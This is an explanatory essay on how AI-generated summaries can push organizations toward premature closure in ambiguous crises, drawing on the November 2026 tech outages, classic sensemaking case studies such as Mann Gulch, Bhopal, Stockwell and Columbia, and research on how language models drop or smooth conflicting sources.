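# How AI-generated summaries affect the way organizations interpret ambiguous crises

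## Ambiguous crises and the summaries organizations rely on

An ambiguous crisis is an urgent, high-stakes situation in which the available evidence fits more than one explanation. Few of the people who must act have time to read the evidence themselves, so most read a summary, increasingly one written by an AI language model. The concern is that a short, fluent summary may lead an organization to settle on one explanation while others are still plausible.

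### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of technology failures disrupted email, air travel and banking in the United States, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide on the 11th. On the 13th, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, led to a nationwide ground stop of more than four hours, the longest in 25 years. On the 16th, United Airlines had an outage and a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed payments. On the 17th, there were outages at Apple, at the hotel company Marriott and on a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). By then shoppers were panic-buying, and on the morning of the 18th Vice President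 JD Vance dropped out of a conference to attend meetings on the outages (Tangermann, 2026, *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*).

Within the week people had put forward at least four explanations:

- A coordinated cyberattack. Politicians of both parties feared that foreign adversaries were secretly at work, according to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*.
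- AI itself. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, a remark that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reported.
- A rush of security patches. AI models were finding software flaws faster than engineers could test the repairs, and hurried repairs broke things. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, against about 170 a year earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, noted.
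- Coincidence. Complicated systems fail all the time, and some weeks collect more failures than others. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quoted a magazine columnist's phrase for it, a "lumpy coincidence".

The government denied an attack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that, "based on what we know today", these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Mullin told the same committee that he was 98 percent confident no adversary was involved. Among the companies, Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix and ruled out AI, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America,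 attributed the banks' outages more broadly to real-time security patching prompted by AI, as Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

Then, on 24 November, news broke of a real cyberattack. According to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), intruders had got into an unclassified system that the CIA uses to analyze public material, and reports of attacks on the Department of Agriculture and an FBI database had come out a few days earlier. These were not the systems that had gone down, but anyone who had concluded that there were no cyberattacks that month had reason to reconsider.

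The choice between explanations mattered because they led to opposite actions. A bank should install security patches faster if it fears attackers, but slow down and test them if it thinks hurried patches are breaking its systems. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini (2026) that staff lack the time to test every update fully and that attackers exploit the known flaws that remain.

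### Missing information and ambiguity

Some of the uncertainty in November came from missing facts that investigation could supply. An FAA contractor had been replacing an old copper line with fiber at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when a router there began flooding the network with data. Silverman (2026) reported in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* that two days later investigators could not yet explain this fault or a similar one in Amarillo, Texas, where crews had done similar work weeks before. By 1 December the head of the FAA had attributed the problem to a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fiber-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Microsoft explained its own outage on 20 November. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the outage to a defect that surfaced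 only when planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from its Teams software and peak North American demand coincided.

Even if every organization on the list published an account as complete as these, the accounts would not explain why the failures came so close together. A botched update could result from a rush to patch or from bad luck, since updates go wrong in ordinary weeks too. JPMorgan's "software bug" fits either explanation. A crisis is ambiguous when the same facts support several explanations and more facts of the same kind don't help people decide between them. The additional facts mostly give people more reports to read, which makes them rely more on summaries.

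Part of the trouble was the word "linked". Officials who denied a link seem to have meant that no single actor or fault connected the outages. The patching explanation requires only that many separate engineering teams were under the same pressure. So Clayton could testify, without contradicting himself, that the outages were separate and that the rate of patching was rising everywhere.

Diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals, does help with ambiguity. The FAA case provides some. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the telecommunications provider had forced the change from copper to fiber, so the most disruptive failure of the week began with a line replacement rather than a security patch. The patching explanation may well hold for the NSA, whose outage Clayton attributed directly to patching, and for some of the banks,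 but it does not cover the whole cluster. As late as 24 November, Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

### Sensemaking and the ways it goes wrong

Sensemaking is the process by which people work out what is happening when events are unclear, and act on that understanding. Acting matters because it produces new evidence. For example, an engineer who reverses an update learns whether the update was at fault. Premature closure, a term from research on medical diagnosis, means settling on one explanation before testing plausible alternatives against the evidence.

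Three well-studied tendencies can push a reader toward one interpretation of an ambiguous crisis. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how information is presented rather than by its content. *Fortune* magazine gave Lichtenberg's story two headlines, one with the words "under attack from rogue AI" and another in which AI "is breaking the internet". The first suggests an attacker and the second a malfunction, so someone who read only a headline could come away with either impression. Anchoring is the influence of the first estimate or explanation a person sees on their later judgment. A manager who heard "cyberattack" in the morning may take "routine maintenance" that afternoon as a cover story. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment, as when a duty officer forwards an AI summary despite having seen a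 log that contradicts it.

An early, confidently worded AI summary could trigger all of these effects at once, which makes them hard to separate in an experiment. They also need different remedies. Rewording a summary might reduce a framing effect without changing a reader's tendency to defer to the machine.

### Three documents that carry the account

A situation report is a short, regular summary of what responders know about an unfolding event. Planning staff in an emergency operations center, or the field office of a relief agency, compile it from phone calls, field reports and figures from other agencies. Incident commanders, ministers, partner agencies and donors use it to make decisions. It usually comes out once a day or once a shift, under fixed headings. Its writers tend to start from the previous edition, so an early error can survive for days.

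Software companies work faster and less formally. When a service fails, engineers open a chat channel and post logs, guesses and test results, sometimes hundreds of messages in an hour. The person leading the response or a colleague keeps a running summary, and many teams now have software that generates one on request. Engineers who join late, support staff who have to update customers, and executives read these summaries.

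Heads of government, ministers and military commanders read intelligence briefs. Analysts write these briefs from human sources, intercepted communications, satellite images and public material, and agencies have begun to use language models in this work.

These readers differ in how easily they can check what they are told. An engineer who doubts the running summary can scroll up to check it. A minister could telephone the field office, though few do. A president almost never sees the intercept behind a sentence in a brief, and depends on the brief to judge how good the source was. Press coverage of the November outages covers the failures and the public statements, but not the internal documents officials used to follow the outages. The outages are therefore direct evidence of how ambiguity arises, but not of the effect of AI summaries.

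### How a language model summarizes many documents

An AI summary is a language model's shortened account of source material. For example, an aide at a bank might ask for a one-page summary of the outages on the evening of 25 November.

First, either the aide chooses files to upload or software searches a collection for them. In a common form of search, called retrieval, the software turns the request and each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. A source that isn't selected has no influence on the page. For example, the 19 November version of Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) predates the news of the CIA breach, which the 25 November version includes under the same headline. If the search returns only the older version, the aide's page will not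 mention a successful cyberattack.

The selected text goes into the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The windows of leading models can hold as much text as several long books. That is plenty for a week of press coverage but far too little for a large bank's system logs. Software has to drop or condense whatever doesn't fit.

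An AI summary is more likely to include several explanations if the documents come with the instruction "List the possible causes and the evidence for each" than if they come with a template that has a single line marked "Root cause", which leaves room for only one. Organizations tend to write such templates for ordinary incidents and reuse them even for unusual ones.

The model then generates the summary one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the documents, the instruction and the words it has already produced, and it selects one of the likelier candidates. For documents $D$, instruction $I$ and a summary made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole text is

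$$P(y \mid D, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid D, I, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model's probabilities are for words, not causes. If ten articles repeat one newspaper's report about patches, the model may become likely to write that patches were to blame, although the ten articles add no independent evidence. Many current models first write out long reasoning in which they can compare explanations, but readers of the finished summary seldom see it. Summaries can also hide smaller conflicts between sources. The Associated Press dates the Microsoft outage to 11 November, and Microsoft dates it to the 12th. A model can give one date, both or neither, and if it gives only one, readers can't tell from that sentence that the sources disagree.

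When material is long or fast-moving, the software may produce summaries of summaries. It splits the documents into batches, has the model summarize each, and then has it summarize the results. In an incident channel, it may combine the morning's summary with the newest messages to make the afternoon's. Later passes work from what earlier passes kept, so a doubt that is left out once stays out unless somebody returns to the sources. The same problem occurs in the press and in human organizations, where theorists call it uncertainty absorption. The claim that banks and the NSA blamed patches began with three unnamed people who spoke to *The Washington Sun*. Stanciuc mentioned the three and added that her own outlet had not verified the report. Forlini repeated the claim and credited the newspaper but did not give the number of sources. *Futurism*, where Tangermann is an editor, ran the headline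 "Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages".

### What would count as evidence

The most direct test of whether AI summaries lead organizations to settle on one explanation too early would give several teams the same conflicting reports and the same deadline. Some teams would get only the reports, some would also get an AI summary, and some would also get a summary of equal length by a human writer. The human-written summary is needed to separate the effect of a machine's summary from the effect of any summary. Researchers would record which explanations each team considers, how probable it thinks each one is, what further evidence it asks for, what it decides, and how fast it changes course when a contrary fact arrives.

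People facing a deadline in a crisis who lack a summary tend to read the first few reports and stop, so an AI summary might widen the range of explanations they consider. Few experiments have tested the effect of such summaries on organizations in live crises. Most of the available evidence comes from tests of models with no reader present, experiments on individuals with little at stake, and studies of teams that had no AI. Each covers only part of the process from the first reports to the final decision, so conclusions about the whole process require inference.

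Settling on an explanation early is not always a mistake. Failed updates are a common cause of outages, so an engineer who suspects the most recent change first will often be right and will restore service sooner than a colleague who investigates every theory equally. The officials who ruled out an attack within days appear to have been right so far about the two largest failures, for which Microsoft and the FAA have since named technical causes. Some actions don't require settling on an explanation. The FAA switched off the broadcasting function on 69 routers before it knew the root cause, a precaution with little downside under several explanations.

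A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the leading explanation is correct, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and $D$ the loss from the delay needed to test it. If the test would settle the matter, acting at once is better when $(1-p)L < D$. Suppose $p$ is Mullin's 98 percent and the test takes one day. If missing a real attack would do ten times as much harm as a day's delay, the expected loss from acting now equals a fifth of a day's delay, so the organization should act. If it would do a hundred times as much harm, the expected loss equals two days' delay, so the organization should run the test first. An experiment that only counted how many explanations people kept open would give indecisive teams high scores, so researchers also need to record whether the teams were right and how much harm their caution caused.

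## How organizations settle on one explanation

Organizations settled on wrong explanations long before language models, and people have always lost information when they summarize for one another. Research on how this happens gives a human baseline for comparison with AI summaries. The evidence comes from studies of a forest fire, a chemical leak, a police operation, a spaceflight and a simulated operating room, in which nobody used AI.

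The best-known theory comes from Karl Weick, an American organizational theorist who developed it through studies of disasters. In his account, people notice a few of the cues around them, fit those cues to a plausible story, and act on it. Their action commits them to the story and changes the situation, often in a way that seems to confirm the story.

### Noticing and explaining at Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed near a small fire at Mann Gulch in Montana. They and the spotters on their plane expected a "10:00 fire", one the crew could surround by 10 the next morning. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argued that the crew clung to this expectation until it was too late, and that less and less of what they saw made sense as a result.

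The flames on the south side of the gulch looked intense, but the foreman, Wag Dodge, had stopped to eat supper and one of the men was taking photographs. The others took their calm as evidence that the fire couldn't be serious. But if the two men were calm only because they too expected a 10:00 fire, their behavior added no independent information, like ten articles that repeat one newspaper's report.

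Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the crew uphill and told them to drop their tools. He lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned. The idea was sound because the main fire would have no fuel there, but it made no sense to men who had not seen what he had. Nobody obeyed, and thirteen men died. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped through a gap in the ridge.

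Only the first part of this story illustrates premature closure. By the end, the crew had lost its explanation and had no replacement. Weick attributes much of the disaster to the collapse of the crew's roles. The men had spread out along the slope, hardly knew one another and could not hear over the fire, so they could not compare impressions. A group that gives up a wrong explanation still needs a way to agree on a better one.

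### Acting and committing at Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant's manual had little guidance on large leaks, and its instruction to operators for cases it did not cover was that "the situation will determine the appropriate action". In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) thought this was incomplete because people often don't know which action is appropriate until they try one and see what happens. Their preconceptions usually guide the first attempt more than the situation does.

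Suppose a gauge shows an unexpected rise in temperature. An operator might tap the gauge, call a supervisor, continue a tea break or go out to look at the tank, and each response leads to different evidence. An operator who suspects a faulty gauge, for example, taps it and learns something about the gauge rather than the tank. After a few such steps, much of what the operator knows about the crisis depends on the first guess.

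Action also creates commitment. When people do something in public, by choice, and can't easily undo it, they look for a strong justification, which tends to become an assumption that nobody checks. Bhopal's managers announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a September 1982 report. According to Weick, they then took safety for granted, and they later disconnected the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool because they considered this a fairly safe way to save money. Uncontrolled heating in the tank then led to the release. The company had also committed itself to secrecy about the process, partly to avoid alarming people. During the leak, staff turned off the warning siren after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes.

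Weick suggested looking for people who are "on record" with claims they can't easily take back, because those claims get the least scrutiny. By that reasoning, Jay Clayton was freer to change his mind after saying "based on what we know today" in November 2026 than Markwayne Mullin was after giving a figure of 98 percent.

The theory doesn't make closure inevitable. The cycle of acting and explaining could in principle lose contact with events, but Weick thought it seldom does, because preconceptions are usually weak, actions are usually new and memories are usually poor. Weick (2010) revised his reading of the case in *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster*, concluding that the normal connection between thinking and acting had broken down at the plant. Staff accepted barely plausible explanations, doubted little and rarely updated their beliefs, and the little sensemaking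 they did through action prolonged the crisis. So Bhopal may be better evidence of what happens when people stop testing their explanations than of how testing normally works.

### A shared frame at Stockwell

On 22 July 2005, police officers in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician on his way to work, believing he was a suicide bomber. Suicide bombers had killed 52 people in the city on 7 July, and four more bombs had failed to explode the day before the shooting. Police were watching the block where de Menezes lived, nine flats with a shared front door, for Hussain Osman, a suspect in the failed attacks. According to *Stockwell One* (2007), the report of the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC) investigation, de Menezes died on a train at Stockwell station 33 minutes after leaving the building.

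No surveillance officer firmly identified de Menezes as Osman. Colville, Pye and Carter (2013), in *Organizing to Counter Terrorism*, used the official report to trace what each officer passed on. Of five officers whose views the paper gives, one thought de Menezes was "possibly identical" to Osman and another saw a likeness to the photograph. Two could not identify him, and the fifth did not believe he was the suspect. A control room officer, known by the pseudonym Pat, relayed their reports to the commander, Cressida Dick. Pat told her that "they think it is him" and that de Menezes was "very, very jumpy". Pat apparently did not pass on the reports that cast doubt on the identification.

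Dick then asked how certain the team was, as a percentage. The surveillance officer who was asked thought the question impossible to answer and said that the man was a "good possible", though nobody had had a close look since. Dick and others recalled Pat answering that the team could not give a percentage "but they believe it is Nettle Tip", the code name for Osman. Pat did not remember saying this. Meanwhile, a firearms officer recalled hearing over the radio that "this was definitely our man".

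The Register (2007), a technology news site, noted that every entry in the surveillance log described an unidentified male. It suggested that the confusion also arose because officers avoided saying the man was definitely not Osman, since anyone who wrongly ruled out a bomber would face terrible consequences. "Possibly" was the safe answer, and their superiors may then have given it too much weight.

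The faulty relay helps to explain why the control room believed it had an identification. Cornelissen, Mantere and Vaara (2014), in *The contraction of meaning*, studied how that belief then held. Using real-time data from the operation, they argued that officers committed themselves collectively to one frame, that of a suicide bomber, over a series of exchanges. Words, emotions and physical cues reinforced each other until the frame excluded other interpretations. Ideas for Leaders' *Bad Framing Leads to Bad Decisions and Bad (Even Fatal) Actions* (2015), a summary of their research, gives examples:

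- "Nervous and twitchy" became "very, very jumpy" as the description moved up the chain of command.
- De Menezes got off his bus, walked away and then caught another. The surveillance team took this as an attempt to shake them off, but he had found the underground station closed.
- Firearms officers thought his jacket looked bulky enough to hide a bomb. It was an ordinary denim jacket, and he had left it unzipped.

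None of these cues was diagnostic, because a commuter who finds his station closed behaves in the same way. They took on significance only because of how the officers had framed the situation.

As de Menezes approached the station, Dick decided that armed officers must arrest him before he entered the underground, and the last message sent was to "stop" him. She later explained that she had meant "stop and detain". But the firearms officers' briefings that morning had pointed to something other than an arrest. They had drawn special ammunition intended to incapacitate a bomber at once, and their superiors had told them to trust the control room and to expect unusual tactics. This matched Operation Kratos, a new police plan for suicide bombers that allowed for a shot to the head without warning, although nobody had announced a Kratos operation. Colville and colleagues concluded that the force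 had added a new procedure without replacing its old ones, so "stop" could mean an arrest or a killing. A jury later convicted the Commissioner's office of breaking health and safety law and attached no personal culpability to Dick.

Keeping the doubts in Pat's messages would have helped the commander, but "stop" would still have had two meanings. An AI summary can likewise preserve every hedge in the original reports and still mislead a reader whose earlier briefings have prepared them for one interpretation. The order to arrest was a reasonable response to a "good possible", since a wrongful arrest does limited and mostly reversible harm. But by the time the order reached the train, it had become a decision to shoot, which requires near certainty.

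### Uncertainty absorption

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for the loss of doubt that occurs when someone draws conclusions from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipient has little means of judging whether the conclusions are correct and has to decide how far to trust the sender.

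March and Simon did not see this as a malfunction. An organization could hardly operate if everyone had to read everything, and a specialist usually understands the raw evidence better than a manager would. But the practice gives whoever is closest to the evidence a lot of influence, because everyone else treats that person's conclusions as facts when they plan. Pat was in this position at Stockwell for half an hour.

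The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows uncertainty absorption in a written summary. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers assessed the possible damage while the crew was in orbit and presented their findings in slides on 24 January. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report discussed one of these slides and included an analysis of it by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of data. The slide's title said that test data indicated "conservatism", which suggested that the engineers' method tended to overestimate the damage. The information that undermined this title appeared near the bottom, under several levels of bullet points. The foam that hit the wing had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the 3-cubic-inch piece in the tests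 from which the engineers were extrapolating.

That slide was already a summary, though it still contained the crucial number. The manager who received the presentation condensed it into a short spoken briefing for the team in charge of the mission. The board found that this briefing left out the engineers' uncertainties and assumptions. Shuttles hit by foam on earlier flights had landed safely, so the mission's managers had some reason to expect the same again, and they treated the strike as damage to repair after landing. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart during re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

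An AI summary often replaces the work of someone like Pat or the NASA manager, and it would be easy to do better than they did. The slide also shows that checking a summary line by line is not enough, because each line may be accurate while the title leads a reader to the wrong conclusion.

### Doctors who fixated and doctors who drifted

Studies of disasters are a poor guide to how often people settle on an explanation too early, because they leave out everyone who avoided a disaster. Jenny Rudolph's study of doctors in training allows some comparison. She put 39 advanced anesthesia residents through the same simulated emergency, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. In the scenario, a 29-year-old woman needs an urgent appendectomy, and her blood oxygen starts to fall soon after the doctor takes over. Asthma, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each explain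 the drop, but some of the evidence contradicts each of them. The actual cause is mucus partly blocking her breathing tube, and treatments for the other conditions bring no lasting improvement.

Rudolph recorded the diagnoses that the doctors voiced and the treatments and tests they tried, and reviewed the videos with them afterward. She sorted the doctors into four groups. Stalled doctors could hardly come up with a diagnosis. Fixated doctors quickly chose a plausible but wrong diagnosis and stuck to it. The largest group, whom Rudolph called "vagabonds", moved from one diagnosis to the next without testing any thoroughly. Adaptive doctors worked through enough steps of treatment and testing to rule diagnoses out. The table below gives figures from *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008). The three middle columns are averages per doctor.

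| Group | Doctors | Different diagnoses considered | Times the favorite diagnosis came up | Treatment steps per diagnosis | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 (5%) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 (28%) | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Drifting | 17 (44%) | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 (23%) | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated doctors considered almost four diagnoses on average, but they kept returning to their favorite. Their premature closure would therefore not show up in a simple count of explanations, and the drifting doctors, none of whom solved the problem, would score highest.

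Some of these differences follow from the way Rudolph sorted the doctors. Only doctors who stuck to a wrong diagnosis counted as fixated, so one who immediately guessed that the tube was blocked and never wavered would presumably have counted as adaptive. The study therefore can't show how often committing quickly leads to the right diagnosis. Rudolph's dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*, attributed the failures to limits in reflection and communication rather than gaps in technical knowledge. Similar errors happen outside the simulator. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2019) described a healthy man whose lungs were difficult to ventilate before oral surgery. His team blamed an airway spasm and did not consider that the breathing tube might have kinked, and the patient died.

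Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, turned these observations into a formal theory. The earlier version by Morrison and colleagues sets out how its three main processes affect one another:

- Interpreting. The more plausible a doctor finds the leading diagnosis, the less weight the doctor gives to new cues. Contrary cues then do less to lower its plausibility, which goes on rising. This loop reinforces itself.
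- Acting. Each step of treatment or testing produces cues, which support the diagnosis if it is right and contradict it if it is wrong. Steps take time, so contrary cues accumulate slowly. They push against the first loop.
- Cultivating alternatives. While the patient fails to improve, a second diagnosis gains plausibility, though more slowly if the doctor feels sure of the first. If it overtakes the first, the doctor switches to it and starts a new series of steps.

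In simplified form, the interpreting loop looks like this:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{P_{\text{new}} - P}{\tau}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = w(P)\,c + \bigl(1 - w(P)\bigr)$$

Here $P$ is the plausibility of the leading diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the time the doctor needs to update it. The number $c$ measures how far the cues support the diagnosis, and $w(P)$ is the weight the doctor gives them, which falls as $P$ rises. Suppose that $P$ is 0.5 and the cues mostly contradict the diagnosis ($c = 0.2$). A doctor who gives the cues a weight of 0.9 moves toward a plausibility of 0.28 and begins to doubt the diagnosis, while one who gives them a weight of 0.3 moves toward 0.76 and becomes more confident despite the contrary evidence.

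In the main simulations, the doctor's first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right. Each new diagnosis has what Morrison and colleagues call a honeymoon period, when belief in it grows faster than the evidence against it. The outcome depends on how much this belief reduces the weight the doctor gives to cues. If the effect is strong, the doctor never abandons the first diagnosis. If it is weak, the doctor rejects the first three and then the correct fourth as well, because evidence confirming it arrives too slowly. If it is moderate, the doctor rejects the wrong diagnoses and keeps the right one.

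Speed also affects whether people drift between explanations. When Morrison and colleagues shortened the time the drifting doctor needed for each step, the doctor found the correct diagnosis and kept it. When new alternatives came up faster, the doctor had to act faster still to avoid drifting. An AI tool that gives an incident team a new list of possible causes every few minutes could cause the same drifting if the team can't test causes at that rate.

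The researchers built the model to reproduce Rudolph's groups, so its success doesn't test the theory. They acknowledge that other settings produce the same behavior. For example, fixation also appears if new diagnoses come to mind too slowly. In the model, acting on a wrong diagnosis always produces evidence against it, but this often doesn't happen in an ambiguous crisis. A bank that delays its security patches and then has no outages for a week can't tell whether the patches had caused the earlier outages or its luck had changed.

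### The case for committing early

Some researchers think some closure is necessary because nobody can investigate every explanation forever. Weick described a trade-off between "dangerous action which produces understanding and safe inaction which produces confusion". People who have committed to a course of action know what to look for, which simplifies the task and makes the stress easier to bear. Morrison and colleagues go further and argue that a doctor needs some bias toward the leading diagnosis to hold it long enough to test it.

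Their figures support this reply, since more doctors drifted (17) than fixated (11), and those who drifted failed just as completely. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation may make drifting more common. They expect drifting when urgency and stakes are high, information arrives late and many explanations are plausible, conditions that nearly define an ambiguous crisis. Techniques that introduce more alternatives, such as devil's advocacy, may therefore harm a team that is drifting, even if they help one that is fixated.

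But the adaptive doctors committed to testing a diagnosis and remained willing to drop it. That carries little risk when the test is quick and its effects are reversible, as when an anesthesiologist checks a breathing tube. The argument is much weaker for an irreversible act like the shooting at Stockwell, and it is also weaker for organizations that have announced their explanation in public. A doctor can change a diagnosis within a minute without embarrassment, but a minister who has told a legislature that there was no attack will find it harder to change the explanation. If Weick is right about commitment, organizations are already more biased toward their leading explanation than an individual doctor is, and probably need less encouragement to hold on to it.

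### How far case studies can be trusted

Researchers usually choose cases because they ended in disaster. In most of them, somebody settled on an explanation early, but unless people do this less often when things go well, it doesn't suggest that settling early causes disasters. If successful fire crews also form a view within minutes and stick to it, settling early explains little about the disaster at Mann Gulch. Later research has added more cases that ended badly. For example, *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) examines a fire that killed 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013.

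The records behind the cases also have weaknesses. Weick took the facts of Mann Gulch from *Young Men and Fire*, a book by Norman Maclean, who began collecting documents about 27 years after the fire. By then Dodge was dead, and a member of the official inquiry had persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. Weick judged that Maclean's mix of interviews, documents, site visits and mathematical models made up for most of this. The blog post *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), however, asks whether Weick's analyses are correct, given how much theory and practical advice others have built on them.

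Much of the evidence about Stockwell came from officers who were speaking to investigators under caution and had reason to protect themselves. According to the IPCC, one member of the surveillance team received words of advice for altering the surveillance log. Colville and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from a single case. They could not interview the people involved, although senior officers agreed with their findings.

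Even so, a good case study can show that a process occurred at least once, and in what order. The Stockwell evidence traces the messages one by one, from the surveillance officers' doubts to a firearms officer's certainty. It can't show how often doubts are lost this way, or whether de Menezes would have lived if Pat had passed on every doubt. Rudolph's study includes successes as well as failures, but it covers one scenario and doctors still in training, and she observed their behavior without trying to change it. To measure the effect of a bad relay, researchers would have to change the relay and keep everything else the same. That is hard in a police control room and much easier with a language model, which can summarize the same conflicting reports hundreds of times.

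## What a language model leaves out when reports conflict

Researchers have had language models summarize many sets of conflicting documents and checked what the summaries kept. Nearly all of this evidence comes from settings other than crises, such as news stories, product reviews, political tweets and encyclopedia articles. One study compares AI-written and human-written situation reports from real disasters, but it did not measure whether the reports kept competing explanations. No organization acted on the summaries in any of the studies.

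The results suggest that good models can keep both sides of a disagreement when asked to. With an ordinary instruction they often don't, and they are especially likely to omit an explanation that only one source supports.

### An invented outbreak

Opinion smoothing happens when a summary merges differing accounts into one apparent consensus. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2021 paper by Amplayo and Lapata, and stresses that smoothing can happen even when the model has all the information, because the disagreement disappears when the model combines the sources.

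For an invented example, suppose that a city's health office receives six messages one evening:

- The clinic has treated 40 people for vomiting. Most of them ate at the harbor festival.
- A newspaper, citing the clinic, blames the festival's food.
- A radio station repeats the newspaper's story.
- The mayor's office, citing media reports, also blames the food.
- A school nurse has six pupils with the same symptoms. None of them went to the festival.
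- The water utility had a low-chlorine alarm at its reservoir at noon. It suspects a faulty sensor and has not tested the water.

Here are two summaries of about the same length:

| Smoothed | Unsmoothed |
|---|---|
| About 46 people have fallen ill with vomiting. The press and the mayor's office blame food from the harbor festival, where most of the clinic's patients ate. The water utility had a chlorine alarm at noon but suspects a faulty sensor. | About 46 people are vomiting, cause unknown. Most of the clinic's 40 patients ate at the harbor festival. The press and the mayor add no new evidence. Six sick pupils did not attend. A low-chlorine alarm sounded at the reservoir, and the utility has not tested the water. |

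The smoothed summary contains no false statement, and it mentions the alarm. But it includes the six pupils in the total of 46 without mentioning them separately, and the reader can't tell that the newspaper, the radio station and the mayor all depend on the clinic for their information. An official who read it would probably close the food stalls. One who read the unsmoothed summary would also have the water tested, and might tell people to boil it. That summary leaves open whether the water is to blame, since the pupils may have caught a stomach virus.

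### How an explanation drops out

Sometimes the model never receives the source. If the health office's software searches its messages for "illness at the harbor festival", the utility's alarm is a poor match because it mentions neither illness nor the festival. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) argues that software misses perspectives when it searches every document with the same query. The system it describes writes a separate query for each document and collects the answers in an outline before writing. Its paragraphs scored 38 to 59 percent higher than those of earlier systems on measures of how many sources they covered and how evenly they treated the two sides, though part of that gain came from the outline. Better searching would not solve the whole problem. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had all six documents about enlarging the European Union in its prompt, yet it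 cited only three and gave mostly arguments in favor.

A model can also leave out a source because of where it appears in the input. Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, gave models ten articles on the same news event and checked which ones contributed to the summary. GPT-4o favored articles near the start and Llama 3.1 those near the end, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet drew slightly less on those in the middle. These models are old now, and their biases differ too much to safely guess which one a newer model has.

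Incident messages usually arrive in chronological order, so a message's position also indicates its age. In tests with synthetic data, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models relied more consistently on how recent evidence was than on explicit information about its reliability. Giving more weight to the latest message helps when it corrects earlier ones but does harm when it is a rumor.

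A summary may omit an explanation that only one source mentions, even if the model reads that source. In one test in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 opinions on tariff policy. The summaries were less representative of people who described their own view as a minority view than of everyone else. The paper attributes the difference to how few such people there were.

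The model may also merge all the sources, as in the smoothed summary of the outbreak, and sometimes it is instructed to. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to write a "single, coherent consensus view" and to respect the majority's decision. That suits citizens who have to reach a decision together, but a majority of messages can't establish what made 46 people ill.

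### Why the number of reports misleads

Many summarization systems treat frequency as a sign of importance, as Aghaebe and colleagues note. This is reasonable for product reviews. If 90 of 100 buyers say a kettle leaks, the design is probably bad, because each buyer tried a separate one.

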